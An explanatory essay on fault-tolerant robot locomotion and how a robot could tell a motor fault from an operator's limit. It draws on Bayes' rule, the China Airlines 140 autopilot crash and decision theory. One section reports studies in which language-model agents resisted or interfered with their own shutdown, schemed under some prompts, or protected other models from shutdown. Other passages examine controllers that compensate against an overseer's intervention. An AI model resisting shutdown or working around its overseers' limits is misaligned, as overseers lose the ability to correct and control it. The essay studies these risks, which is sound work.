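A robot that is about to fall has no time for eight trials. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), trained a walking policy that adjusts within a fraction of a second, using only the robot's normal movements. In simulation they varied 17 quantities: the robot's mass and where it sits (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction of the ground and its local height. One neural network, $\mu$, squeezes these 17 numbers, $e_t$, into a summary of eight, and the policy $\pi$ uses the summary to choose target angles for the joints:

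$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the joint angles and speeds, the body's tilt and the foot contacts. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the summary ends up containing whatever information increases the policy's reward.

A real robot cannot look up the friction of the ground, so the researchers trained a second network, $\phi$, to estimate the summary from the last half-second of states and commands:

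$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1}, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

This works because a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one in a way that depends on load, friction and motor strength. The network converts this difference directly into a summary that guides the policy. On a Unitree A1 robot, the network updates this summary ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

In simulated tests where conditions changed during each trial, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% for a policy given the true summary. A policy trained on the same variation without any summary succeeded in 62.4%. When a network estimated the 17 quantities directly, instead of the summary, success dropped to 56.5%. On the real robot, the policy walked over sand and mud without a failure, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and carried up to 12 kg, about its own weight.

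The comparison with 56.5% shows why a designer might prefer not to separate body and world. Kumar and colleagues point out that different conditions can have identical effects on what the robot senses, and that the summary need not be correct as long as it leads to the right action. On the oily sheet, the summary shifted, the torque at the knee rose, and the rhythm of the gait recovered. The supplementary material to *RMA* describes the same sequence after someone threw a 5 kg load onto the robot's back. The researchers plotted different components of the summary in these two cases, so the summary may partly separate some causes, but the training does not require this. An overseer who reads the summary's eight numbers has no guide to what they mean.

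The method's name can also suggest more fault tolerance than the training provides. Training varied motor strength only between 90% and 110% of normal, so it did not cover a knee that delivers 40%. Later researchers extended the approach to real faults. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* describes a policy for a 68 kg four-legged robot, trained on joints that lose some or all of their power. The policy uses a hidden summary of 32 numbers. During training, a second network scores the policy's actions and receives information about which joint is faulty. The policy learns to reproduce that network's summary from its own recent sensor readings. Two consecutive readings gave most of the benefit, and longer histories added little.

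That policy also controls its step rate, which matters because a heavy robot, unlike a light one, cannot keep itself from falling by taking quick, small steps. After a knee fault, it typically switched to walking on three legs, stepping faster while one foot was on the ground and slower while two were. A comparison policy that could not control its step rate also switched to three legs but moved more jerkily. Knee faults were the hardest to handle in simulation. The researchers showed the real robot recovering on flat ground after one knee suddenly lost power.

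### What training against pushes rewards

Many walking policies also train against random pushes. Kumar and colleagues did not use them, relying on uneven terrain to make the robot steady, but *Bridge the Gap* (2025) includes pushes on the trunk among its random variations, while the robot has to walk at a commanded velocity. In *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the simulated robot receives a sudden change of velocity of up to 1 metre per second every 15 seconds, as well as steady forces on its body. The main term of its reward is

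$$r = \exp\!\left(-4\,\lVert v^{\text{cmd}} - v \rVert^2\right)$$

where $v^{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded horizontal velocity and $v$ the actual one. A robot moving exactly as commanded earns 1. A push that takes it 0.5 metres per second off course reduces this to 0.37, and a push of 1 metre per second reduces it to 0.02. The policy gets the rest back only by returning to the commanded motion. Some tests use the same standard. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports shoves of up to 5 metres per second in each horizontal direction, with the robot's height showing whether it fell and whether it recovered.

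This training rewards the robot equally for undoing any push, whether the push stands for a gust of wind, a collision or a person trying to hold the robot back. Most users want a steady robot, and one that toppled at every nudge would be dangerous. The operator also keeps one reliable way to control the robot, because $v^{\text{cmd}}$ comes from outside the policy. If the operator sets it to zero, standing still earns the full reward, and the policy will resist being pushed along. Because the robot is trained to obey the velocity command and resist physical intervention, a bystander without the controller is in a weaker position than the operator.

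### An estimate for each joint

Zhang and colleagues model a weak motor by multiplying its command by the joint's health, and they replace the hidden summary with an estimate of each joint's health. In simulation they set the true health values, so they can train a network called HealthNet to estimate them by minimising the squared error. HealthNet receives the current observation and the last ten steps of observations and commands. The policy receives the current observation and HealthNet's estimates, and learns to use them through reinforcement learning. At deployment the true health values are unknown, so only the estimates are available.

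With HealthNet, the policy learns how to handle weak joints from reward alone, without an instruction to push harder at them. In a Go2 (a small four-legged robot from Unitree) with five weakened joints, the policy shifted effort to other joints while still using the remaining strength of the weak ones. This is an advantage over a simple "working" or "broken" label, which would discard a joint that still had 60% of its strength.

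Zhang and colleagues compared the method with two baseline policies, one trained without weakened joints and one trained with the same weakened joints as the method but without HealthNet. The scores are average total rewards over many combinations of one to eight weakened joints out of twelve. Cassie is a two-legged robot.

| Simulated robot and ground | No weakened joints in training | Weakened joints, no health estimate | Weakened joints and health estimate |
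|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Go2, rough | 18.01 | 20.46 | 27.88 |
| Cassie, flat | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
| Cassie, rough | 16.94 | 20.57 | 38.29 |

On flat ground, training with weak joints raised the Go2's score by 5.85, and adding the health estimate raised it by another 17.85. Knowing which joint is weak seems to matter more than having trained with weak joints. A version with one health value for the whole robot reached 82.3% of the full method's performance, which suggests that separate values for each joint also matter. However, all the experiments were in simulation, and in about 6% of the Go2 conditions the method did no better than the first baseline. The comparison also did not include a learned summary like that of Kumar and colleagues, who had found explicit estimates worse. The two results do not contradict each other, because the explicit version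 Kumar and colleagues tested had to estimate friction, load and terrain as well as motor strength.

A robot can also use a diagnosis to switch between separate policies. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) trains one "expert" for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. A fault detector picks the expert from recent sensor readings. The experts share the first layers of the network and differ in the rest, so that the skill of dragging the body with two front legs does not interfere with that of trotting. The experts beat a single policy in all three fault conditions, by the widest margin when both hind legs had failed. Their smallest networks performed about as well as the single policy's largest.

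The drawback is that each expert learns only from robots with its own fault. With four conditions, the researchers had to simulate more than 16,384 robots at once to give each expert about 4,096, and each additional fault would need its own group of robots. A knee at 40% strength is also hard to classify for a detector that chooses between whole failed legs. In the test on a real Go2, the researchers switched off both hind legs, and the robot walked back to its starting point on its front legs. They then restored the hind legs, switched off only the left one and sent the robot over rocks. An operator was steering by joystick and wanted the robot to continue, so compensating was the right response here.

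A legged robot with an arm on its back has to lean to reach some objects. If its front right leg has failed, reaching for something low on that side makes it fall. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability of a fault at each of the 12 leg joints from the last five time steps, and locates a new fault within about 0.05 seconds. A second module, which controls posture, then changes the requested lean. In one test with a weak front left knee, the share of the load on that leg dropped from 30.7% to 20.0% while the arm kept its target. Across six joints with a complete loss of power, the robot survived 80.8% of simulated trials, compared with 70.3% without the posture module and 52.5% when the leg policy had no fault estimate. The fault estimate makes the robot give up part of a planned movement, which is closer to what an operator who limits a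 joint might want.

### The knee with an operator's limit

None of these studies tested a limit set by an overseer, so the effect of one can only be inferred from how the joint-health method works. If the controller commanded 10 newton-metres at the knee and the operator's limit allowed only 4, the observations might be the same as those from a worn motor. In that case, HealthNet would estimate the knee's health at about 0.4, the value that best fits a command of 10 with the effect of 4. The policy would then rely less on that knee and more on the other joints, as its training rewarded it for doing.

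Whether this defeats the operator's purpose depends on the reason for the limit. If the motor was overheating, the operator would want the robot to shift the load to other legs. If the operator meant to slow the robot because a person had come close, shifting the load is the wrong response, and a better estimator would make the problem worse by helping the robot recover sooner. The operator could avoid this by lowering the commanded speed, if the policy, like most of those above, is rewarded for following that command.

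The estimate of 0.4 might also change with the command. If the limit is a fixed maximum of 4 newton-metres, the apparent health would be 0.4 for a command of 10, 0.8 for 5 and 1 for 3. Zhang and colleagues' model has one multiplier per joint, usually constant during an episode, and they leave weakness that changes over time to future work. An apparent health that rises as the command falls would suggest a torque limit rather than a uniformly weak motor, but it would not show who or what set the limit.

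An operator could check the reported health of 0.4 against their limits, as with an explicit body model, but the policy acts on the estimate within a fraction of a second.

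## Telling a fault from an operator's intervention

A joint-health estimate of 0.4 measures how weak the knee is but doesn't identify the cause. To choose between causes, the robot needs to know how common each one is and how likely its observations are under each, which it can combine using Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule for the knee

Suppose the knee delivers 4 newton-metres instead of 10, and the only possible causes are a worn motor ($F$, for fault) and an operator's limit ($O$). Mud and combinations of causes would add terms but no new principle. After the robot observes some evidence $D$, the odds of a limit are

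$$\frac{P(O \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(D \mid O)}{P(D \mid F)}$$

If nine in ten such gaps come from wear, the odds of a limit start at 1 to 9. If both causes predict the weak torque equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9, however precisely or often the agent measures the torque.

Timing can help. Suppose the gap began just after the operator pressed a button on the remote control. A limit might produce this sequence 60% of the time, since operators can also set limits that take effect later, while a motor would wear out at that moment by coincidence only 2% of the time. The evidence is then 30 times as likely under a limit, and the odds become 30 to 9:

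$$P(O \mid D) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.77$$

If no such action came before the gap, the likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.98, and the probability of a limit falls from 0.1 to about 0.04. The robot can make either calculation only if it keeps a record of what the operator did. A policy whose inputs are joint angles, body tilt and past commands has no such record.

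The calculation also needs the right hypotheses. If the designer lists wear as the only cause, then

$$P(F \mid D) = \frac{P(F)\,P(D \mid F)}{P(F)\,P(D \mid F)} = 1$$

for any evidence that wear could possibly produce. The button press, which raised the probability of a limit to 0.77 a moment ago, now has no effect at all. Listing more kinds of wear would only divide the same certainty among them.

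### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Picking the more probable cause is not enough, because the two possible mistakes can differ greatly in cost. Let $p$ be the probability of an override, $g$ the gain from compensating for a real fault, and $c$ the cost of compensating against an override. If doing nothing scores 0, compensating pays only when

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,c > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

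With a gain of 1 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. At the starting probability of 0.1, the robot should leave the knee alone, even though wear is nine times as likely as a limit, because compensating has an expected value of $0.9 - 10 = -9.1$. The absence of a button press lowers the probability of a limit to 0.04, which is still too high. To get from 0.1 to below the threshold, the robot needs evidence more than 11 times as likely under wear as under a limit, which a reply from the operator might provide.

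These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the robot is about to fall down a staircase, compensating for a real fault might be worth 20. The robot should then stop only if the probability of an intervention is above one in six, so at 0.1 it should catch itself. With the original stakes, if only one gap in a thousand comes from an operator, the robot may compensate routinely. But a button press just before the gap would raise the probability to about 3%, and the robot should then stop.

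Setting $c$ to 100 also assumes that the robot's reward penalizes defeating the operator's limit. If the reward counts only the distance covered, $c$ is zero. The robot then expects to gain by compensating unless it is certain that the operator imposed the limit, so better diagnosis would not restrain it.

A robot that can't tell wear from an operator's torque limit could run a test, but the test may be unsafe. Suppose wear would multiply every command by 0.4, and an operator's limit would cap torque at 4 newton-metres. A command of 25 would produce 10 under wear and 4 under the limit, a difference of 6. A command of 4 would produce 1.6 under wear and 4 under the limit, a difference of 2.4. Either command could distinguish the two causes, but the Cornell robot's rule is to choose the movement for which its models' predictions differ most, so it would choose 25. If the leg isn't moving because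 a person is holding it, the robot would then push harder against that person. A designer could penalise forceful tests, so that the robot would choose the gentler command as long as its sensors could detect the smaller difference. Neither test would identify an operator who scales the torque instead of capping it, because that would have the same effect as wear.

### A closed list of causes

Real systems do leave the operator off the list. Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, trained a network to name the damage to a simulated walking robot after a single trial. It works in four steps:

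1. When the robot's reward drops below a threshold, its computer runs a simulation of a healthy robot alongside the real movement.
2. The program records the difference between the two sets of sensor readings for up to 50 time steps.
3. A network reads this series of differences and gives a probability for each type of damage on its list.
4. The walking policy receives the diagnosis as an extra input and adjusts the gait.

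The list has two types of damage, a jammed joint and a missing lower leg, with at most one per leg and two in total. For $n$ legs and $k$ types, the number of classes is

$$1 + kn + k^2\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 33 for four legs and 73 for six. With 50 time steps and the most training data, the network named the right class in 96.8% of cases for the four-legged robot and 87.6% for the six-legged one. After only 10 steps, the figure for six legs was 47.8%, so a quick diagnosis was wrong more often than right. The diagnosis was useful all the same. A policy that received the type of damage covered more ground than one trained on the same damage without being told, with average forward rewards 60.7% higher on four legs and 31.5% higher on six.

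All these accuracy figures are for damage that belongs to one of the network's known classes. The network's last layer is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so all the probability goes to the 33 or 73 known classes whatever has happened. Verma and colleagues expect the network to assign unknown damage to the class it most resembles, so they argue that complete failure will be rare. That is plausible for walking, since a gait for similar damage is probably better than the old gait. They left testing this expectation to later work.

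An operator's intervention could look like one of the listed faults. In the simulation, a jammed joint hardly moves however hard the motor turns, and a joint that an operator has locked behaves the same way. The network would presumably report a jam with high confidence, correctly detecting that the joint hardly moves but getting the cause wrong. The operator's limit on the knee has no close match, because the list has no weak motors, yet the network would still have to choose a listed fault. Adding an "unknown" class would help only if the robot responded to it by stopping or asking, and the designer would have to guess how often unlisted causes produce a given reading.

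### Intended and accidental contact

Robot arms that work next to people face a physical version of the same problem, because a person's hand and a failing motor can have the same effect on a joint. De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, a university lecture, uses one calculation to detect both. The robot's computer compares the torque it commanded with the torque that would explain the observed motion. The missing torque is $\tau_f$, and the program's running estimate of it, the residual $r$, follows

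$$\dot{r} = K(\tau_f - r)$$

where $K$ sets how quickly the estimate catches up. With a gain of 50, as in De Luca's experiments, this takes a few hundredths of a second. The method needs an accurate model of the healthy robot but no list of possible faults, so it avoids the mistake of forcing every cause into a known class.

The knee's residual would settle at 6 newton-metres if the motor lost a fixed share of its torque, if it reached its maximum torque, or if a person pushed back with 6 newton-metres. De Luca's list of fault types includes the first two and ends with "any (collisions!)", which would cover the push. The method can detect a 10% loss of power that is invisible in a plot of the joint positions. But a machine with $n$ joints yields only $n$ independent residuals of this kind, so the method can separate at most $n$ faults that may occur together.

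With additional structure, a robot can sometimes tell a motor fault from a collision. Gaz, Cristofaro and De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of actuator faults and collisions*, did this without special contact sensors in simulations of a two-link arm with a flexible forearm. A related study of such an arm, *A Nonlinear Observer for a Flexible Robot Arm* (Gaz, Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), treats a mismatch between measured and estimated outputs as a sign of a fault or a collision. But a robot that detects contact with a person still has to work out whether the person meant to touch it.

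*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) divides the handling of a contact into seven phases. The robot first tries to avoid the contact, then detects it, locates it on its body, and estimates its force and direction. In the fifth phase, it classifies the contact as accidental or intentional, light or severe, and brief, repeated or lasting. It then reacts, and finally decides what to do about its original task. Detecting, locating and measuring a contact require only physics and a model of the robot, but classifying it depends on context, such as the task and what the person is doing, because a stumble and a deliberate push can apply the same force at the same place.

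Stopping is the simplest reaction, and it suits a robot that has not finished its diagnosis. But a stopped arm can block a person or hold them in an awkward position. What the robot should do after stopping was "still a relatively open problem" in 2017. Haddadin and colleagues give the example of a robot that classifies a contact as intentional and infers that the person wants to start working with it. But a person who grips the arm to keep it away from something is also making intentional contact.

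Recent robots have much more context to work with. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) connects a robot to a general-purpose AI model that writes small monitoring programs for it. A program might watch the cameras and, if a person comes within 0.3 metres, stop the robot and return control to the AI model. On a real arm, each check took 0.24 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds for the AI model to decide what to do next, so the arm could stop before the model interpreted what had happened. When a person blocked the arm, it still hung up a mug or a towel without touching them in 13 of 20 trials. A version that consulted the same AI model only between movements never succeeded.

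The researchers also built a simulated benchmark of 168 kitchen scenes, in which a person gets in the robot's way, moves an object it needs, changes something like a door or a tap, or works close by. They class all four as disturbances. If the person closes a refrigerator that the robot needs open, the robot must open it again or adjust its plan. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and never touches the person, so a robot that gave up because someone seemed to object would fail. This rule is fair for these scenes, because the simulated people are mopping or chopping vegetables and aren't trying to stop the robot. In the real trials, though, the arm resumed once no hand had been in view for two seconds, so it would have started again even if a person had reached in to stop it.

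The benchmark also tested a fixed rule that held the robot still whenever the person was within 0.6 metres. The rule avoided contact in 86.0% of the relevant scenes, compared with 81.3% when the AI model could rewrite its monitoring programs, but it cut task success from 38.7% to 16.1%. A designer who scores only completed tasks would drop the rule, but it might be worth keeping if some of those people are expected to be overseers.

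### China Airlines Flight 140

An aircraft accident shows what can happen when an automatic system compensates for its operator. This account follows the official Japanese investigation, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the flight system to abandon the landing and climb. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its intended path. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode, but the crew did not manage to. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots while the go-around mode was still active, possibly for help in getting back to the landing path.

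The first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to bring the nose down. On this aircraft, a hard enough push disconnected the autopilot from the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that the wheel moves. The autopilot kept control of the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached, and adjusted it to hold the aircraft to the programmed climb. Over about 18 seconds, the stabiliser moved from −5.3 to −12.3 degrees, close to its nose-up limit, while the elevators were pointing the nose down. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a short account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes this movement as "compensation" for the pilot's input.

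When the autopilots disengaged, the stabiliser stayed where it was. The nose rose, and a system meant to prevent stalls responded by increasing the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, tried to continue the landing, and then decided to climb away. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

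The investigators concluded that no failure or malfunction of the aircraft had contributed. The autopilot and the override function both worked as designed, but the override was limited. The pilot's push moved one control surface, and the autopilot could still move another to cancel it, much as a robot with a limited knee can shift the load to its other legs. The investigators' twelve contributing factors involve the crew as well as the automation, and include the crew's poor understanding of the flight modes, the captain's delay in taking over and weak coordination between the pilots.

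The pilots also had to judge whether the autopilot was malfunctioning. According to the flight manual, the override was there to protect them from an autopilot behaving abnormally, but a caution in the same manual prohibited overriding one that was working normally. The manual gave no criterion for telling the two apart. Airbus had originally included a sound that warned of stabiliser movement, but removed it for flight under autopilot after British regulators asked for fewer warnings during automatic landings. The remaining indicators were a display and two trim wheels beside the pilots, in a dark cockpit at night.

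Similar conflicts between pilots and autopilots had caused serious incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission judged that this modification would have prevented the dangerous stabiliser position at Nagoya. But Airbus had labelled it "recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight computers next needed repair.

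The modification disconnected the autopilot when the pilot pushed hard, whatever the reason. This makes sense when disconnecting the autopilot by mistake does much less harm than leaving it working against the pilot's inputs. However, the modification did not apply in go-around mode below 400 feet. In August 1994, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended a disconnection that would work at any altitude and in any mode, along with a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moves. French, Japanese and American regulators made the existing modification compulsory that year.

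### Ambiguous instructions to language models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language-model agents interfered with their own shutdown in tests. One explanation is that a model "wants" to survive. Another is that it has misjudged what its user wants, much as a robot might mistake a limit set by its operator for a fault.

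*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 analysis by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, supports the second explanation. In the test the team studied, the model had to solve maths problems, then learned that it would be shut down before it could submit its answers, so it had two conflicting instructions. The researchers varied the instructions and counted how often Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, complied at once. They treated any other action as non-compliance, including trying to save its work first.

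| What the model knew | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has finished the task | 100% |

In 89% of the cases where the model failed to comply after the advance notice, its written reasoning suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. One researcher compared this to an escape room player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game, and wonders whether the announcement is another puzzle. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied once the priority was clear, in all 500 runs of each model.

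The replacement result is the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted replacement most. Still, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers do not claim that their wording would work in other settings, and they accept that the model could have a mild preference for survival hidden by its tendency to follow instructions.

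Palisade Research, which developed the original test, disagrees that ambiguous instructions are enough to explain why models resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter wording mostly reduced resistance, except in xAI's Grok 4, where it rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade concluded that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions and found that they improved compliance considerably, though less than its own did. That is a reasonable reply for the three models Google DeepMind tested, which did not include Grok 4. An explanation based on ambiguity would still have to account for why a clearer instruction made Grok 4 slightly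 less compliant, or at least no more so.

One reader raised a different objection in the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, arguing that a model can follow the instruction to allow shutdown and still have reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help with its task. The instruction outweighs that reasoning in this case, the reader said, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a more capable model might find. One of the researchers answered that a goal the user sets for one task is much less worrying than a goal the model carries from task to task, because the user can add a constraint and give it priority. The reader replied that the risk is about the same if almost every task gives the model a new reason to avoid interference. They mostly disagree about whether written priorities will keep working as models improve, which tests on models from 2025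 can't settle.

Later tests on other behaviour give mixed evidence. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities to pursue unauthorised aims during coding work inside Google. The models did not take them unprompted, but sometimes did when their instructions encouraged them to act as independent agents or gave them a hidden goal. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Song, a researcher whose team studied whether models protect one another from shutdown, said the team's prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task or goal. If so, emphatic instructions cannot explain the team's results, although the models may still have misread what the users wanted.

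## Counting the chance of failure when choosing an action

An agent that cannot tell why its actions fail can still estimate how often they fail and allow for that chance when it chooses. Pollock (2002) argued in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* that the standard theory of rational choice, as people usually apply it, leaves out this estimate.

### Pollock's argument

Decision theory gives each act $A$ an expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes $O$, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

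$$EV(A) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

Here $U(O)$ is the value, or utility, of an outcome. A rational agent picks an act with the highest expected value. Pollock objects as follows:

1. The expected value of an act covers only what happens if the agent performs it.
2. Agents can fail to perform ordinary acts, and sometimes they cannot even try.
3. The chance of failing matters to which act it is rational to choose.
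4. Expected value, applied to ordinary acts, therefore omits something that matters.

Pollock uses the term *action omnipotence* for the assumption that agents always perform the acts they choose. In his example, a person would rather see a film than read at home, but can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film averages only over outcomes in which the person goes, so the chance of a strike does not affect it.

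Suppose act A is worth 10 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, with a 50% chance of each. Act B is worth 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that assumes success compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. If it counts failures, A has an expected value of 0 and B has 3.8, so B is better. Multiplying only the value of success by its probability gives 5 for A and 3.8 for B, which wrongly favors A because it ignores the damage from failing. Pollock rejects this shortcut for the same reason, noting that a person who fails to move a boulder with a pry bar may still pull a muscle. With these values, A is better only if it succeeds more than 69% of the time.

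An obvious repair is to treat *trying* as the act. Suppose someone offers you \$10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or \$100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed and may not have recovered by then. Trying the right finger is worth more as long as the chance of success is above 10%. But Pollock points out that trying can be impossible too. If you have watched a wooden block burn up, nothing you do would count as trying to paint it red, and a general cannot try to attack with a plane that the enemy has already destroyed. His full measure therefore includes the probability of being able to try:

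$$\text{expected utility}(A) = P(\text{can try } A)\,\bigl[EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{nil} \mid \text{can try } A)\bigr]$$

"Nil" means doing none of the alternatives, and subtracting its value removes whatever the agent would have had anyway. Suppose you get \$10 whatever you do. One act adds another \$10, but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it, while a second act adds \$1 for certain. Multiplying each act's total by the chance of being able to try it gives \$10 for the first and \$11 for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order. Pollock's measure subtracts the \$10 first, which gives \$5 and \$1. He proves that ranking acts this way is equivalent to ranking policies of the form "try A if you can".

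In a Markov decision process whose actions are commands, the transition probabilities already account for the chance that the body fails to carry out a command. The first factor in Pollock's formula adds the chance that the command is never sent, because the program has crashed or an operator has switched off the controller.

### Decisions as options

Pollock also considered treating decisions as the things an agent chooses between, but rejected the idea. Hedden (2012) defends it in "Options and the Subjective Ought", a chapter of *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. He requires that an agent be able to take each of its options, believe that it can, and have the same options as any other agent with the same beliefs and desires. Suppose Jane faces a raging creek that she is able to cross, while her double, who has the same beliefs and desires, faces one that she cannot cross. If crossing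 is an option, only Jane has it, and neither woman can tell which of the two she is. If the options are decisions, both women have the same ones, and crossing the creek is a possible consequence of deciding to cross.

This does not change the ranking of acts A and B, since deciding on A is still worth 0 and deciding on B is still worth 3.8. It lets decision theory keep its original formula, with the chance of failure now among the outcomes. The effects of the decision itself also count. Pollock thought they should not. His decision to run for Congress might anger his wife even if she would enjoy the campaign, and he considered that anger irrelevant to whether he should run. Hedden argues that someone who believes God punishes people for deciding to skip church, but not for oversleeping, should not decide to stay at home, however pleasant staying at home would be. Hedden's answer seems better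 for a machine, which can get the results of an action only by issuing a command, along with any side effects of that command.

Something can also block a decision before the agent makes it. Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon that monitors a person's brain and steps in if the person is about to decide the wrong way. Hedden held that rationality makes no demands on someone whom such a demon is obstructing. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies with a guardian angel who would block only a decision to jump into a woodchipper. A man under her protection who buys lottery tickets when he could have invested his money has still chosen badly. Hedden later limited his claim to demons that block the option that looks best. Koon then imagines an imp that blocks investing, and observes that buying lottery tickets is still better than jumping into the woodchipper. This objection looks right,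 because a robot whose operator has disabled one command still has better and worse commands to choose from.

### The trembling hand

Game theorists use very small chances of error to test whether a plan is reasonable. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, added a stricter test. It supposes that any player's hand might tremble, so that each possible move has at least a small probability. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if each strategy remains a best response along some sequence of such errors as their probabilities shrink to zero.

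Two players each either press a button or wait. Both receive 1 if both press, and otherwise both receive 0. If each expects the other to wait, neither can gain by pressing, so "both wait" is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose, though, that a player who means to wait presses by accident one time in a thousand. Pressing is then worth 0.001 to the other player, while waiting is still worth 0, so pressing is better, however rare the accidents are. Only "both press" therefore passes Selten's test.

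An agent's own later errors can matter in the same way. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) describes a one-player game in which the player can take a payoff of 1 at once or go on to a second choice between 1 and 0. A player who is certain of choosing correctly has no reason to prefer either option. But if the player errs one time in a thousand at the second choice, going on is worth only 0.999 on average, so taking the 1 at once is better. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, a refinement of Selten's idea, permits going on because it has players allow for other people's errors but not for their own future ones. Blume and Meier find this strange in a world where mistakes are possible.

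In both games, the chance of error decides the choice only because the options are otherwise tied. A rare error can outweigh a real advantage only if it causes a large loss. If going on normally led to 1.01 but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to −100, its expected value would be about 0.91, so the certain 1 would still be better.

### Professor Procrastinate

Trembles are random, but people can also foresee that they will fail through weakness of will. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed such a case in 1986, adapting an example by Holly Smith. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. The professor is able to write the review, but if she agrees to, she won't. If she agrees and writes it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she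 agrees and never writes it, the student gets no offer. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reviewer and gets a second-rate offer.

If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, *actualists* hold that the professor should decline, because declining is worth 5 and agreeing would actually lead to the outcome worth 0. *Possibilists* hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could carry out. Both accept the same facts about her, but actualists treat her lapse as fixed when evaluating her present choice, while possibilists refuse to because whether she writes the review is up to her. If her lapse is uncertain, an agent that counts its chance of failure would agree when the chance of writing the review is above 50%.

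Jackson and Pargetter defended an unusual form of actualism on which the professor ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write. She cannot do both, but they reply, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she said yes and wrote, the reason for saying no, which is that she wouldn't write, would disappear.

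Each simple view has a consequence that is hard to accept. Possibilists must say that the professor should agree to write the review, even if she won't write it and the student would come to terrible harm without it. They reply that she also has a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write it. Actualists seem to excuse people for their own bad character. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he should kill one today, even though he could kill nobody.

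On a middle position, what the agent should do depends on what she can settle now. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a course of action *securable* if the agent can form an intention now that she would then carry out. On this view, the professor should agree if a firm intention today would get the review written, and should otherwise plan around her lapse. Hedden similarly holds that she should decide to decline if she believes she won't write. She can then be criticized only for being unable to control her later self, or for lacking evidence for her belief. The securability test suits machines well. Suppose a robot's planner tends to overload a knee near the end of a long walk. If the robot can set a torque limit at the start that its planner will later follow, it can take the long walk. If it would later remove the limit, it should choose a shorter walk.

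### An agent made from the world's own parts

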